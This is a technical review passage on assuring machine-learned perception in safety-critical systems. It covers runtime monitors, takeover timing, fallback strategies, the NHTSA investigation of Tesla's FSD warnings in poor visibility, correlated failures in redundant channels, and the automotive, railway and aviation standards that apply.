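Some machines can be monitored with a simple sensor. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile factory robot that must not hit people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. This works because the robot can stop for any obstacle. A car has to stop for a pedestrian but often needs to slow only slightly for a moving vehicle, and a simple laser cannot tell them apart. If the car stopped for everything the laser detected, it would be almost unusable.

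*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) similarly argues that most designs for keeping vehicles running after a failure were made for conventional control systems and do not monitor learned perception. It adds two monitors to the perception system, one for its function and one for anomalies, so the vehicle can continue after perception fails.

A monitor can also correct an estimate instead of rejecting it. Miao and colleagues' method makes the controller act on the most dangerous situation consistent with the camera's estimate. They tested it in 54 simulated scenarios. With perfect information, all 54 ended safely, so perception, not the controllers, caused the 45 unsafe runs with the ordinary perception system. The correction made most of those 45 runs safe and kept the other nine safe. But with only nine such runs, the rule for failure-free tests means the correction could still make more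 than a quarter of otherwise safe drives unsafe.

### The time left for a takeover

An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. Let t_detect be the time from the first bad prediction to the alarm, t_takeover the time from the alarm until the fallback takes effect, and t_harm the time from the first bad prediction until the last moment when the fallback can still prevent an accident. The system must satisfy

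t_detect + t_takeover < t_harm

For a car that can stop in v²/(2a) and has a pedestrian at distance D when the bad predictions begin,

t_harm = (D − v² / (2a)) / v

If D is 30 metres and the speed is 20 metres per second, t_harm is 0.25 seconds. A monitor that takes 0.1 seconds and brakes that take another 0.1 seconds just meet the condition.

If a human driver needs two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the total response time is 2.1 seconds, and the pedestrian must be at least 67 metres away when the problem starts. In fog that limits visibility to 40 metres, t_harm is only 0.75 seconds when the pedestrian first becomes visible. Even an immediate warning about the pedestrian would be too late for this driver, so the monitor has to warn about the fog before anyone appears in it.

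Slowing down gains time because the car covers the distance more slowly and needs less of it to stop. At 10 metres a second, the car needs about 6 metres to stop, so 40 metres of visibility leave 3.4 seconds before it must brake. If the driver needs 2.1 seconds in total, the car can safely travel at up to about 13.5 metres a second (49 kilometres an hour) in this fog. Reducing speed is therefore a useful first response to an uncertain alarm.

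Forecasting can also give the system more time to react. Suppose visibility is 100 metres and shrinks by 10 metres every second as the car drives into fog. It reaches the 67-metre limit after 3.3 seconds. A monitor that extrapolates the trend two seconds ahead can raise the alarm after 1.3 seconds, when visibility is still 87 metres. Sometimes the fog will thin out and the forecast will be wrong, so looking further ahead usually causes more false alarms.

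### When stopping is dangerous

Yang and Wang distinguish three kinds of fallback. A fail-safe system moves to a state of minimal risk, for example by stopping the car or halting a medical treatment. A fail-degraded system continues more cautiously, and a fail-operational one switches to a backup that keeps providing the service.

The first kind requires a safe state that the system can reach in time. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it can land. A ventilator that switches off when its sensor readings look doubtful may kill the patient. Disconnecting a battery pack is a good response to a suspected fault in a parked car, but a bad one in an electric aircraft during take-off. A train can usually stop safely, but not in a tunnel filling with smoke.

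A car can stop safely only in some places. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, reports that a Tesla Model 3 was stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, with its driver assistance engaged, when another vehicle hit it from behind and killed the driver. A driver in Florida had died in a nearly identical crash weeks earlier. Whatever made these cars stop, a fallback that stops a car in a fast lane would expose it to the same danger. To reach the hard shoulder instead, the car has to find the lane markings and check for other traffic, and its perception may no longer be able to do either. A system that cannot reach a safe state needs a backup that can continue the task and will not fail for the same reason as the main system.

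### Tesla's warnings in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla concerns a monitor that relies on the human driver as its fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system steers and brakes by itself, but the driver must supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also introduced a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when conditions impair the cameras and to warn the driver.

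NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD, covering about 2.4 million vehicles, on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened with FSD engaged after the car entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), a news site on electric transport, this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with the number of deaths still at one. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents that might be related.

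NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, with missing or late warnings. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A warning just before impact does not meet the timing condition, because the driver needs time to react and the car needs time to slow down.

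Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also notes that Tesla said publicly in April 2025 that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminated the degradation caused by glare.

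NHTSA wrote in March that the data "raise concerns" about both the original detector and the updated one, and in a later letter to Tesla it called the failure to detect and warn an "alleged defect", but it has not concluded that the cars are defective. The nine crashes also don't give a failure rate for the detector, because they are cases in which the system and the driver both failed, and drives in which a timely warning prevented a crash leave no crash report. The count may also be too low, because Tesla said limitations in its data prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged.

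NHTSA's letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, asks Tesla for the missing figures. Tesla must state how long the system takes to recognise each condition, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. It must also provide the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector, the monthly mileage with FSD, and a list of conditions that the system cannot recognise. NHTSA also asks about changes meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether they led to more misses.

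In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of the effect on safety. A less noticeable alert could be a sensible response to frequent false alarms, but drivers might also take longer to take over. NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they needed to intervene.

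In the letter, NHTSA also asks for material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system but does not quote it. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about the individual crashes, the radar document and needless braking. The questions about the changed alert and the detector's error counts were still due in August. By early December 2026, the investigation appeared to be still open with no recall, and Tesla's answers did not appear to be public.

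## Redundant channels and the problem of shared errors

A monitor can only reject a doubtful prediction, whereas a second channel can supply a better one because it has its own sensor, model or computer for detecting the same pedestrians. If each of two channels misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Independence also makes testing much easier, because by the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of one miss in 1,000 for each channel takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, while testing a claim of one in a million directly takes three million.

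Both benefits of redundancy depend on the channels failing independently. In a common-cause failure, several channels fail for the same reason, such as fog or a broken power supply. Multiplying their individual failure probabilities then gives a figure far too low for the probability that they all fail together.

### Situations that are hard for every channel

Channels can fail together even if they have no parts in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed this for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs such teams might write that fail on input x. For two programs picked at random, averaging over all inputs gives

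P(one fails) = E[θ]
P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance, Var(θ), is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams worked separately.

Suppose that 1 per cent of pedestrian encounters happen in low sun, where each of two channels independently misses 10 per cent of people, and that neither misses anyone in other conditions. Each channel misses 0.01 × 0.1, or one person in 1,000. Both miss the same person in 0.01 × 0.1², or one in 10,000, of encounters, which is 100 times the figure for fully independent channels. With a third channel of the same kind, all three miss one person in 100,000 instead of one in a billion. Hardware engineers use a similar quantity, the beta factor, for the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel, which is 10 per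 cent in this example.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extended the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods, A and B. The joint failure probability becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where the covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that it can also be negative, in which case the pair is more reliable than an independent one. The table keeps each channel's miss rate at one in 1,000, with 1 per cent of encounters hard for each, and varies only how far those encounters overlap.

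| Hard encounters that the channels share | Both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 10,000 |
| One in ten | 1 in 100,000 |
| One in 100 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| None | Never |

A second channel with mediocre average performance can improve dependability more than one with an excellent average that performs poorly in the same conditions as the first channel.

### An experiment with 27 programs

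In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the project with one another, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before running a million more. On average, a program failed about 700 of the million tests, and six programs never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

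The published counts also show that redundancy helped. A randomly chosen pair of programs failed together on about 13 tests in a million. This was 54 times less often than the average single program failed, but about 36 times more often than if the programs had failed independently.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its results. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from different universities shared faults.

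The programs were short, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson cautioned that the result might not extend to other applications. They later defended the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some proponents of multi-version programming of describing it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, even with better programmers, no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates life-critical systems require, because joint failures are too rare to observe.

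### Do neural networks make the same mistakes?

Neural networks may have more in common than the students' programs did, because developers often train them on the same images with the same labels. Researchers have only begun to measure the errors that these networks share in perception. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes measures that compare several detectors object by object, but tests the measures only on images from a driving simulator. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies which objects make camera and lidar detectors disagree.

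More figures on shared errors exist for language models. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) gave five models the same 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between any two models' correct answers. If two pedestrian channels each missed one person in 1,000 and their misses had a correlation of 0.38, both would miss about one person in 2,600. Language models doing calculations are a poor stand-in for pedestrian detectors, and rare errors may overlap less than common ones. But the low-sun example above corresponds to a correlation of only 0.1, so even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit of a second channel.

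*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar errors, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their higher accuracy. Its preliminary analysis suggests that using a different architecture may not be enough to make the errors differ. If the same is true of detectors, improving both channels could make their errors less independent.

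Evidence is mixed on whether perception components with different architectures make different errors. The pedestrian detectors compared earlier all did worse on people with their legs together, while the two lidar networks were vulnerable to different corruptions. Training the channels on different data can help if, for example, only one team recorded children, but it cannot restore a pedestrian whom glare has erased from the image. Using a different sensor probably helps most because it changes the measurement itself. This is an inference from how the failures arise, and direct comparisons of differences in architecture, training data and sensor seem to be lacking.

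*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) applies similar reasoning to detecting people in orchards. Its design combines different sensors, algorithms and processors, including a lidar check for high-visibility vests simple enough to run on a microcontroller. It advises against one lidar neural network because the network's algorithm resembles the one that already processes the stereo camera's images.

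### Voting rules

When channels disagree, the system needs a rule for deciding whether to brake. The table gives figures per million cases, on the assumption that each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in one empty scene in 1,000. In the "shared" columns, these errors are concentrated in 1 per cent of cases, as in the low-sun example.

| The car brakes if | Misses, independent | Misses, shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, shared |
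|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only channel reports a person | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two does | 1 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,900 |
| Both of two do | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1 | 100 |
| Two of three do | 3 | 280 | 3 | 280 |
| Any of three does | 0.001 | 10 | 3,000 | 2,700 |

A two-out-of-three vote reduces both kinds of error, but only by a factor of 3.6 if the errors are shared. In very hard situations, it can even perform worse than a single channel. For example, if each channel misses 60 per cent of people in thick fog, the vote misses 65 per cent.

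The best rule depends on what the system can do when channels disagree. Knight and Leveson describe the slat and flap control of the Airbus A310, which ran two different programs and disconnected if their outputs differed for too long. Disconnecting was acceptable because the crew had backup procedures for continuing the flight and landing. A Swedish railway system turned signals red when its two programs disagreed.

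Requiring sensors to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms but also miss real hazards. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) reports a small test in which an infrared motion sensor detected all 40 intrusions but also produced 39 false triggers. Requiring an ultrasonic distance sensor to confirm each alarm removed all the false triggers but reduced detections to 34 (85 per cent). Combining the sensors' degrees of confidence instead of their yes-or-no outputs raised detections to 95 per cent, still without false triggers.

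*Safe Road-Crossing by Autonomous Wheelchairs* (2024) also found that yes-or-no votes discard useful information. Voting detected only half of the dangerous cases, and 38 per cent of its alarms were correct. Combining the measured distances before judging the danger raised detection to 91 per cent and correct alarms to 95 per cent.

However, combining sensors early loses some of the protection of separate channels. A single network that merges camera and lidar data is one channel with two inputs, and a fault in either input can corrupt its whole output, as the delayed lidar frame did in the security study.

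### What camera, radar and lidar still share

Camera, lidar and radar rely on different physics, so low sun can blind the camera while the radar keeps measuring distances. Each sensor has weaknesses, which Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions*, report as ranging from dependence on visibility or on an object's material to poor resolution.

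According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently when the cause is a single environmental problem such as sun glare, but not always in other cases. A software fault can freeze or delay data before the sensors' readings are combined. Bad weather and a worn or displaced sensor can together produce errors that look like ordinary clutter, which a detector designed for single faults may miss.

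Fog weakens cameras and lidar at the same time, so a car with cameras, lidar and radar may effectively have only radar left. Training labels are a less visible source of shared errors. If annotators mark people in camera images and software copies the marks to the lidar data, the camera and lidar networks are both trained to treat anyone the annotators missed as background.

A shared computer limits how reliable two redundant channels can be together. Suppose two otherwise independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both depend on a power supply that fails once in 10 million hours. However good the channels are, the combined failure rate cannot fall below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is ten times the ASIL D limit for random hardware failures. Separate supplies would remove this shared cause of failure, but the channels might still share a clock, a connector or the driver software.

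### Splitting an ASIL between channels

ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a safety requirement between redundant elements, a method called ASIL decomposition. For example, an ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one ASIL C and one ASIL A. This is attractive when one element is a neural network that would be very hard to develop to ASIL D.

When a safety requirement is split between two redundant elements, each must be able to meet the original requirement alone. Engineers must also show that the elements are sufficiently independent, meaning that no single cause disables both and a failure in one does not spread to the other. Two copies of the same software are not normally independent enough. The split allows each element to be developed less rigorously, but the limit on random hardware failures still applies to the complete function.

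A camera channel and a lidar channel could have separate computers, power supplies and development teams, and both could still fail in fog even though no component is broken. This is a functional insufficiency, which ISO 21448 covers. Splitting a safety requirement between the two channels (decomposition) does not show that they miss different pedestrians, so the manufacturer also needs evidence of how often both miss the same person.

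### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022), Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska proposed an obstacle detection module with two channels. One uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing with hand-written rules. If the channels give different distances, the module uses the shorter one, and if they disagree for long about whether there is an obstacle, it reports a failure. To estimate the combined failure probability, the researchers multiplied the channels' failure probabilities, because the two methods work so differently. They limited the design to freight trains, metros and trams, since evidence for reliable obstacle detection extends only to 120 kilometres an hour.

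Gleirscher and colleagues evaluate this design quantitatively. Their module reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. They combine three such modules, and the train brakes unless all three report that the track is clear.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | Assumed | 4% |
| Both channels in a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.16% |
| Obstacles or degraded images | 2 a day | 0.083 an hour |
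| Hazard rate with one module | 0.083 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ an hour |
| Hazard rate with three modules | 0.083 × 0.0016³ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ an hour |

Gleirscher and colleagues give 6 × 10⁻⁵ for one module, which does not match their formula, but the error does not affect the final figure. They take 10⁻⁷ an hour (SIL 3) as the tolerable rate, because a freight train's collision with an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train's. Even with cameras alone, the three-module system's rate would be almost 300 times lower than that. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues extended the analysis in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) and report that railway experts found the input probabilities plausible.

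The result depends on all six channels missing obstacles independently. Suppose instead that one encounter in ten is hard, and that each channel misses the obstacle in 40 per cent of hard encounters and in none of the others. Each channel still misses 4 per cent on average, but all six miss the same obstacle in 0.1 × 0.4⁶, or 0.04 per cent, of encounters. The hazard rate rises to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which is 100,000 times the published figure and 340 times the limit.

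Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can affect every camera. They expect at least one channel to detect the degraded images and stop the train. This is plausible for thick fog, which leaves no shapes in the image, but less plausible for thin fog that hides only a distant obstacle.

To check independence in other conditions, they propose finding the pixels essential to each channel's decision and testing statistically whether the two sets are related, but they report no results. Even a favourable result would be weak evidence, because two channels can rely on different parts of a person and still both fail when the whole person is in shadow. Counting joint misses would be more direct. Under the limit, all six channels may miss the same obstacle in at most 1.2 of every million encounters. By the 3/n rule, showing that the system meets this limit would take about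 2.5 million independent encounters without a joint miss.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, although any one of the six channels can stop the train. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar, which would make the channels more diverse, but if any single channel can still stop the train, each addition could also cause needless stops.

Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe a later project's safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The project could not show that it had dealt with unreliability in corner cases, the rare situations on which the calculation depends. Doing so would require a way to find those cases within the operational domain, evidence that the model performs well enough on them, and a monitor that reliably recognises situations missing from the training data.

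## What safety standards and regulators require

A manufacturer that has test results, a monitor and a second channel must still convince an assessor that the whole system is safe enough. Safety standards describe the evidence assessors look for, and regulators decide whether a product may be sold or operated. Committees wrote the older standards for conventional software and have recently added documents for learned predictors.

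### Standards made for hand-written code

IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 control software faults through the V-model process and techniques that depend on the integrity level. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* counts 75 such techniques in the software part of the automotive standard, 34 for single software units. Some, such as testing extreme input values, work on any component. A neural network would need a substitute for the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code together, because nobody can follow the reasoning in a million weights. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no equivalent in a network.

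Engineers can still apply other techniques, but learn little from them. At high integrity levels, for example, they measure branch coverage, the share of a program's branches that their tests have exercised. A pedestrian detector performs nearly the same operations on every image, so one picture of an empty road can bring coverage close to 100 per cent before anyone has tested the detector on a pedestrian.

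The larger obstacle is that ISO 26262 assumes engineers can specify a component completely. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* suggests that rules alone may never define "pedestrian", so examples may be unavoidable. It recommends relaxing the requirement for complete specification of perception components and using partial specifications where possible, for example that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. It also considers better training data alone unlikely to make the error rate acceptable at a high ASIL, and therefore argues that the standard should require fault tolerance, such as redundant recognisers trained on different data.

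The second edition of IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2010, contains little about AI. It advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. This advice does not address a learned model that performs the safety function itself, although people sometimes read it as a ban on all learned models. The IEC has been preparing a third edition.

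ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 partly fills the gap. As a technical report, it gives advice but contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes, and the table adds possible examples.

| Class | Can engineers assure it? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing safety standards | A regression with a few coefficients that engineers can review |
| II | Not with existing standards alone, but they can identify the missing properties and methods to achieve them | A battery-charge network with a conventional monitor |
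| III | No sufficient set of methods is known | A network that keeps learning while it controls the brakes |

TR 5469 also classifies systems by how they use AI. A pedestrian detector that can trigger braking by itself is in the most demanding group, while AI that engineers use only during development is in a lower one. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A specification sets requirements that an assessor can check a product against. With TR 5469 alone, the assessor has to judge case by case whether the extra measures for a class II model are enough.

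### What ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 add for cars

ISO 21448 covers harm from functional insufficiencies. Engineers search for triggering conditions, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with an acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues show why this can lead to a different result from ISO 26262. They describe a hands-free driving feature that may switch on by mistake near a motorway. Under ISO 26262, it received no ASIL, partly because that situation is rare. ISO 21448 does not exempt a hazard at this stage for being rare. Engineers must assess the remaining risk if the hazard can injure someone and people cannot always control it.

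The acceptance criterion can follow one of several principles. A manufacturer may argue that the car is at least as safe overall as a competent human driver or the system it replaces, that its benefits outweigh the risks it adds, or that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. These arguments can lead to different conclusions. For example, a system that prevented the deaths of 100 car occupants a year and caused the deaths of 20 pedestrians would save lives overall but make walking more dangerous. Engineers then divide the overall criterion into targets for particular driving scenarios, which they can test in simulation, on a track or on the road.

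ISO/PAS 8800 applies when an AI model contributes to the risk of a safety-critical function. It adds an AI life cycle to the other two standards. Developers start a safety argument, derive requirements for the AI system, collect and check data, train the model, and test it alone and inside the vehicle system. The dataset has its own life cycle, with requirements, design, safety analysis and maintenance. After release, developers must watch for new risks, and a modified AI system needs new approval before it is used on the road again.

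Abbaspour and colleagues work through the step from a general requirement to testable numbers. The hands-free feature must confirm that the car is on a permitted road. From this they derive the following requirements, among others:

- The system classifies the road correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, with at most one wrong classification in ten hours.
- It calculates its confidence at least five times a second and requests a safe state within 100 milliseconds if the value falls below 0.80.
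- If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds, the car alerts the driver and slows to 10 kilometres an hour or less.

They present the list as an illustration, but an assessor would have to read such numbers together. At five results a second, ten hours contain 180,000 results, so an accuracy of 99 per cent would permit 1,800 errors, while the second half of the same requirement permits one. The drift requirement could itself create a hazard, because a car that slows to 10 kilometres an hour on a motorway is likely to be hit from behind. Each number can be traced to a safety concern, as the standard requires, but may still be wrong.

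### Building a safety case

Automotive and railway assessors often expect the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to write one. Goal Structuring Notation is a diagram that breaks a high-level goal into smaller goals until evidence can support each one. Claims-Argument-Evidence links each claim to its evidence through an explicit argument. Either could include the claim that a detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians in low sun, supported by 3,000 encounters without a miss.

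A weak argument can still have a neat diagram. Chen and colleagues note that teams sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made, and that the notation gives little help in judging whether the evidence is good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 therefore adds defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. For the low-sun claim, a defeater could be that all 3,000 encounters took place on two streets. The team must either refute it, for instance by testing elsewhere, or openly accept the remaining risk.

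UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists known pitfalls and topics that the safety case must address, and it calls for independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a particular design process or set a pass mark for performance. The manufacturer defines safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that would show if an assumption in the safety case were wrong. For example, if the safety case assumes that the detector never loses a tracked pedestrian for more than ten images, the cars can record how often it loses one for longer.

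AMLAS (Hawkins et al., 2021) is a method that focuses on the learned component. Each of its six stages adds a part to the safety case.

| Stage | What a team might have to show for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the detector does in the braking system, and in which operational domain |
| Requirements | That the permitted miss rate and length of gaps follow from the hazard analysis |
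| Data | That the images include enough children, wheelchair users and wet roads |
| Learning | That the choice of model and training method suits the requirements |
| Verification | That the detector meets the requirements on data not used in training |
| Deployment | That it still does so on the car's computer and with the car's camera |

Chen and colleagues list several weaknesses of AMLAS: the new kinds of evidence are difficult and expensive to produce and validate, much of the work is manual, and the method focuses more on development than on models that adapt in service. Their own template covers the full life of a self-driving system and adds checks for people, machines, methods, materials, measurements and surroundings at each stage. They apply it to end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands. In 2017, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* recommended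 that the standard not encourage such designs, because a system without stable, separate components is hard to assess piece by piece. The template helps a team find missing evidence, but an end-to-end system still lacks those components.

### A battery-charge estimator under two standards

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) applies the automotive standards to a network that estimates how full a car battery is. The dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, because the car may then keep charging a full battery, which can overheat and, in the worst case, release gas into the passenger compartment.

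Skoglund and colleagues use a network that other researchers trained on laboratory data from a lithium-ion cell. The network estimates the cell's charge as a percentage from 300 successive readings each of voltage, current and temperature. A separate conventional monitor uses voltage and temperature to block estimates that could lead to overheating. Engineers can assign most of the safety requirements to the monitor because it is simple enough to develop to a high integrity level. But some requirements still apply to the network if it can fail in any way that the monitor cannot stop.

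The table shows how they divide the work and what evidence the study contains.

| Part | Standard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Complete battery function | ISO 26262 | A list of suitable tests |
| Conventional monitor | ISO 26262 | None; they plan to evaluate it later |
| Conventional processing before and after the network | ISO 26262 | None reported |
| Network | ISO/PAS 8800 | Tests with faulty inputs |
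| Training data | ISO/PAS 8800 | Criteria for quality and continued validity |

The study leaves out ISO 21448 because the estimator has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar. Ageing cells still create a functional insufficiency, which the study addresses through ISO/PAS 8800 by requiring in-service checks that the training data remain valid.

For the tests, Skoglund and colleagues took data from a complete discharge and fixed one bit of one input at 0 or 1 throughout. They repeated this for 62 of the 64 bits of each of the three inputs, which makes 372 combinations, and compared each series of estimates with the series from undamaged data. Voltage faults changed the estimates most, followed by current faults and then temperature faults. The size of the change in an input was a poor guide to the change in the estimates. Fixing bits at 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other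 inputs, but these temperature faults affected the estimates least.

A monitor could probably catch only some of these faults. The software scales every input to between 0 and 1. If the lowest exponent bit is stuck at 1, a scaled voltage of 0.8 becomes 1.6, which a simple range check would reject. If the next exponent bit is stuck at 0, the same voltage becomes 0.2, which passes the check. Comparing the voltage with earlier readings might reveal a sudden drop, but not if the fault is present from the start. The monitor also depends on voltage, so if it reads the same sensor as the network, one fault could cause errors in both.

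The evidence is narrow. The test compares damaged estimates with undamaged ones, not with the true charge, so it measures sensitivity to faults rather than accuracy. The model was trained on only six mixed discharge cycles, and the tests used a version that works well at 25 degrees Celsius. Overcharging, the hazard of interest, happens during charging. Skoglund and colleagues believe their results are also illustrative for charging, but they did not test this. The study is useful for working out which standard applies to which part, but it provides little of the evidence that a safety case for this estimator would need.

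### Aviation's draft standard for learned components

Aviation has had the same difficulty with DO-178C, its main software standard. Christensen and colleagues describe a mismatch between the standard's fixed stages and documents and machine learning's repeated rounds of training and testing. Developers have shown that some learned components, such as a classifier for runway signs, can fit the conventional process up to design assurance level (DAL) C, but higher levels need new methods. The UK Civil Aviation Authority similarly states in a special condition (an extra requirement for a design that the ordinary rules did not foresee) that the certification specifications for small aeroplanes do not adequately cover machine learning.

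The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed "learning assurance", which would shift attention to whether the data are correct and complete and how the model learns from them (Aviation Today, 2021). EASA considered the main challenge to be guaranteeing that a model will perform adequately on data it was not trained on.

A joint committee of the standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE has been turning this idea into a detailed standard since 2019. The standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes its development process as W-shaped. The first V covers the design and validation of the model, and the second covers its implementation and its verification on the hardware that will fly. The second V should reveal differences between the original network and the converted copy.

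SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft to the FAA, describes a cautious first issue that covers only supervised models, meaning those trained on labelled examples, and requires their weights to stay fixed in service. Developers may not use it for functions that need an assurance level above DAL C, the middle of five levels, which applies when a failure would have major effects but not hazardous or catastrophic ones. This excludes any network whose error could by itself cause a crash. Pai's system for warning pilots of "No Entry" signs would qualify because a failed warning counts as minor.

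The draft groups the learned model with the data processing it needs into a machine-learning constituent, which developers assure as one unit. It treats sensors, graphics processors, memory and data links as hardware that can fail randomly, and the model as software. A deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, although a qualified model may have documented open problems.

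The same presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted errors, so a "correct" model can still make mistakes. A sign detector that misses 10 per cent of single images could be correct if its requirement permits 10 per cent. This is a practical way to avoid the dispute over whether a learned model has a failure rate, but whether the model counts as correct then depends on the requirement and on the data used to test it.

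Treating sensor failures as random hardware failures also leaves some problems to other parts of the standard. This approach suits a camera that stops working after 10,000 hours, but not glare from low sun or a graphics processor's rounding, which affect every unit of the same type alike. Developers must address glare when they define the operational domain and rounding when they verify the model on its hardware.

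After the first American ballot ended in April 2025, the committee had about 1,800 comments to deal with and aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but it missed that date. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) still called ED-324 a draft in October. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which announces a meeting for 7 December 2026, also lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information and example uses are due in June 2027, so the first developers to apply the standard may have to work without them. The committee plans to cover more techniques in a second issue, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

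### EASA's rules

EASA classifies AI by the role people keep. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person who oversees its actions, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no real-time human involvement. These levels differ from the DAL, which depends on the harm a failure could cause. An assistant that only suggests a landing speed is at Level 1, but a wrong suggestion may still have serious consequences if the pilot follows it.

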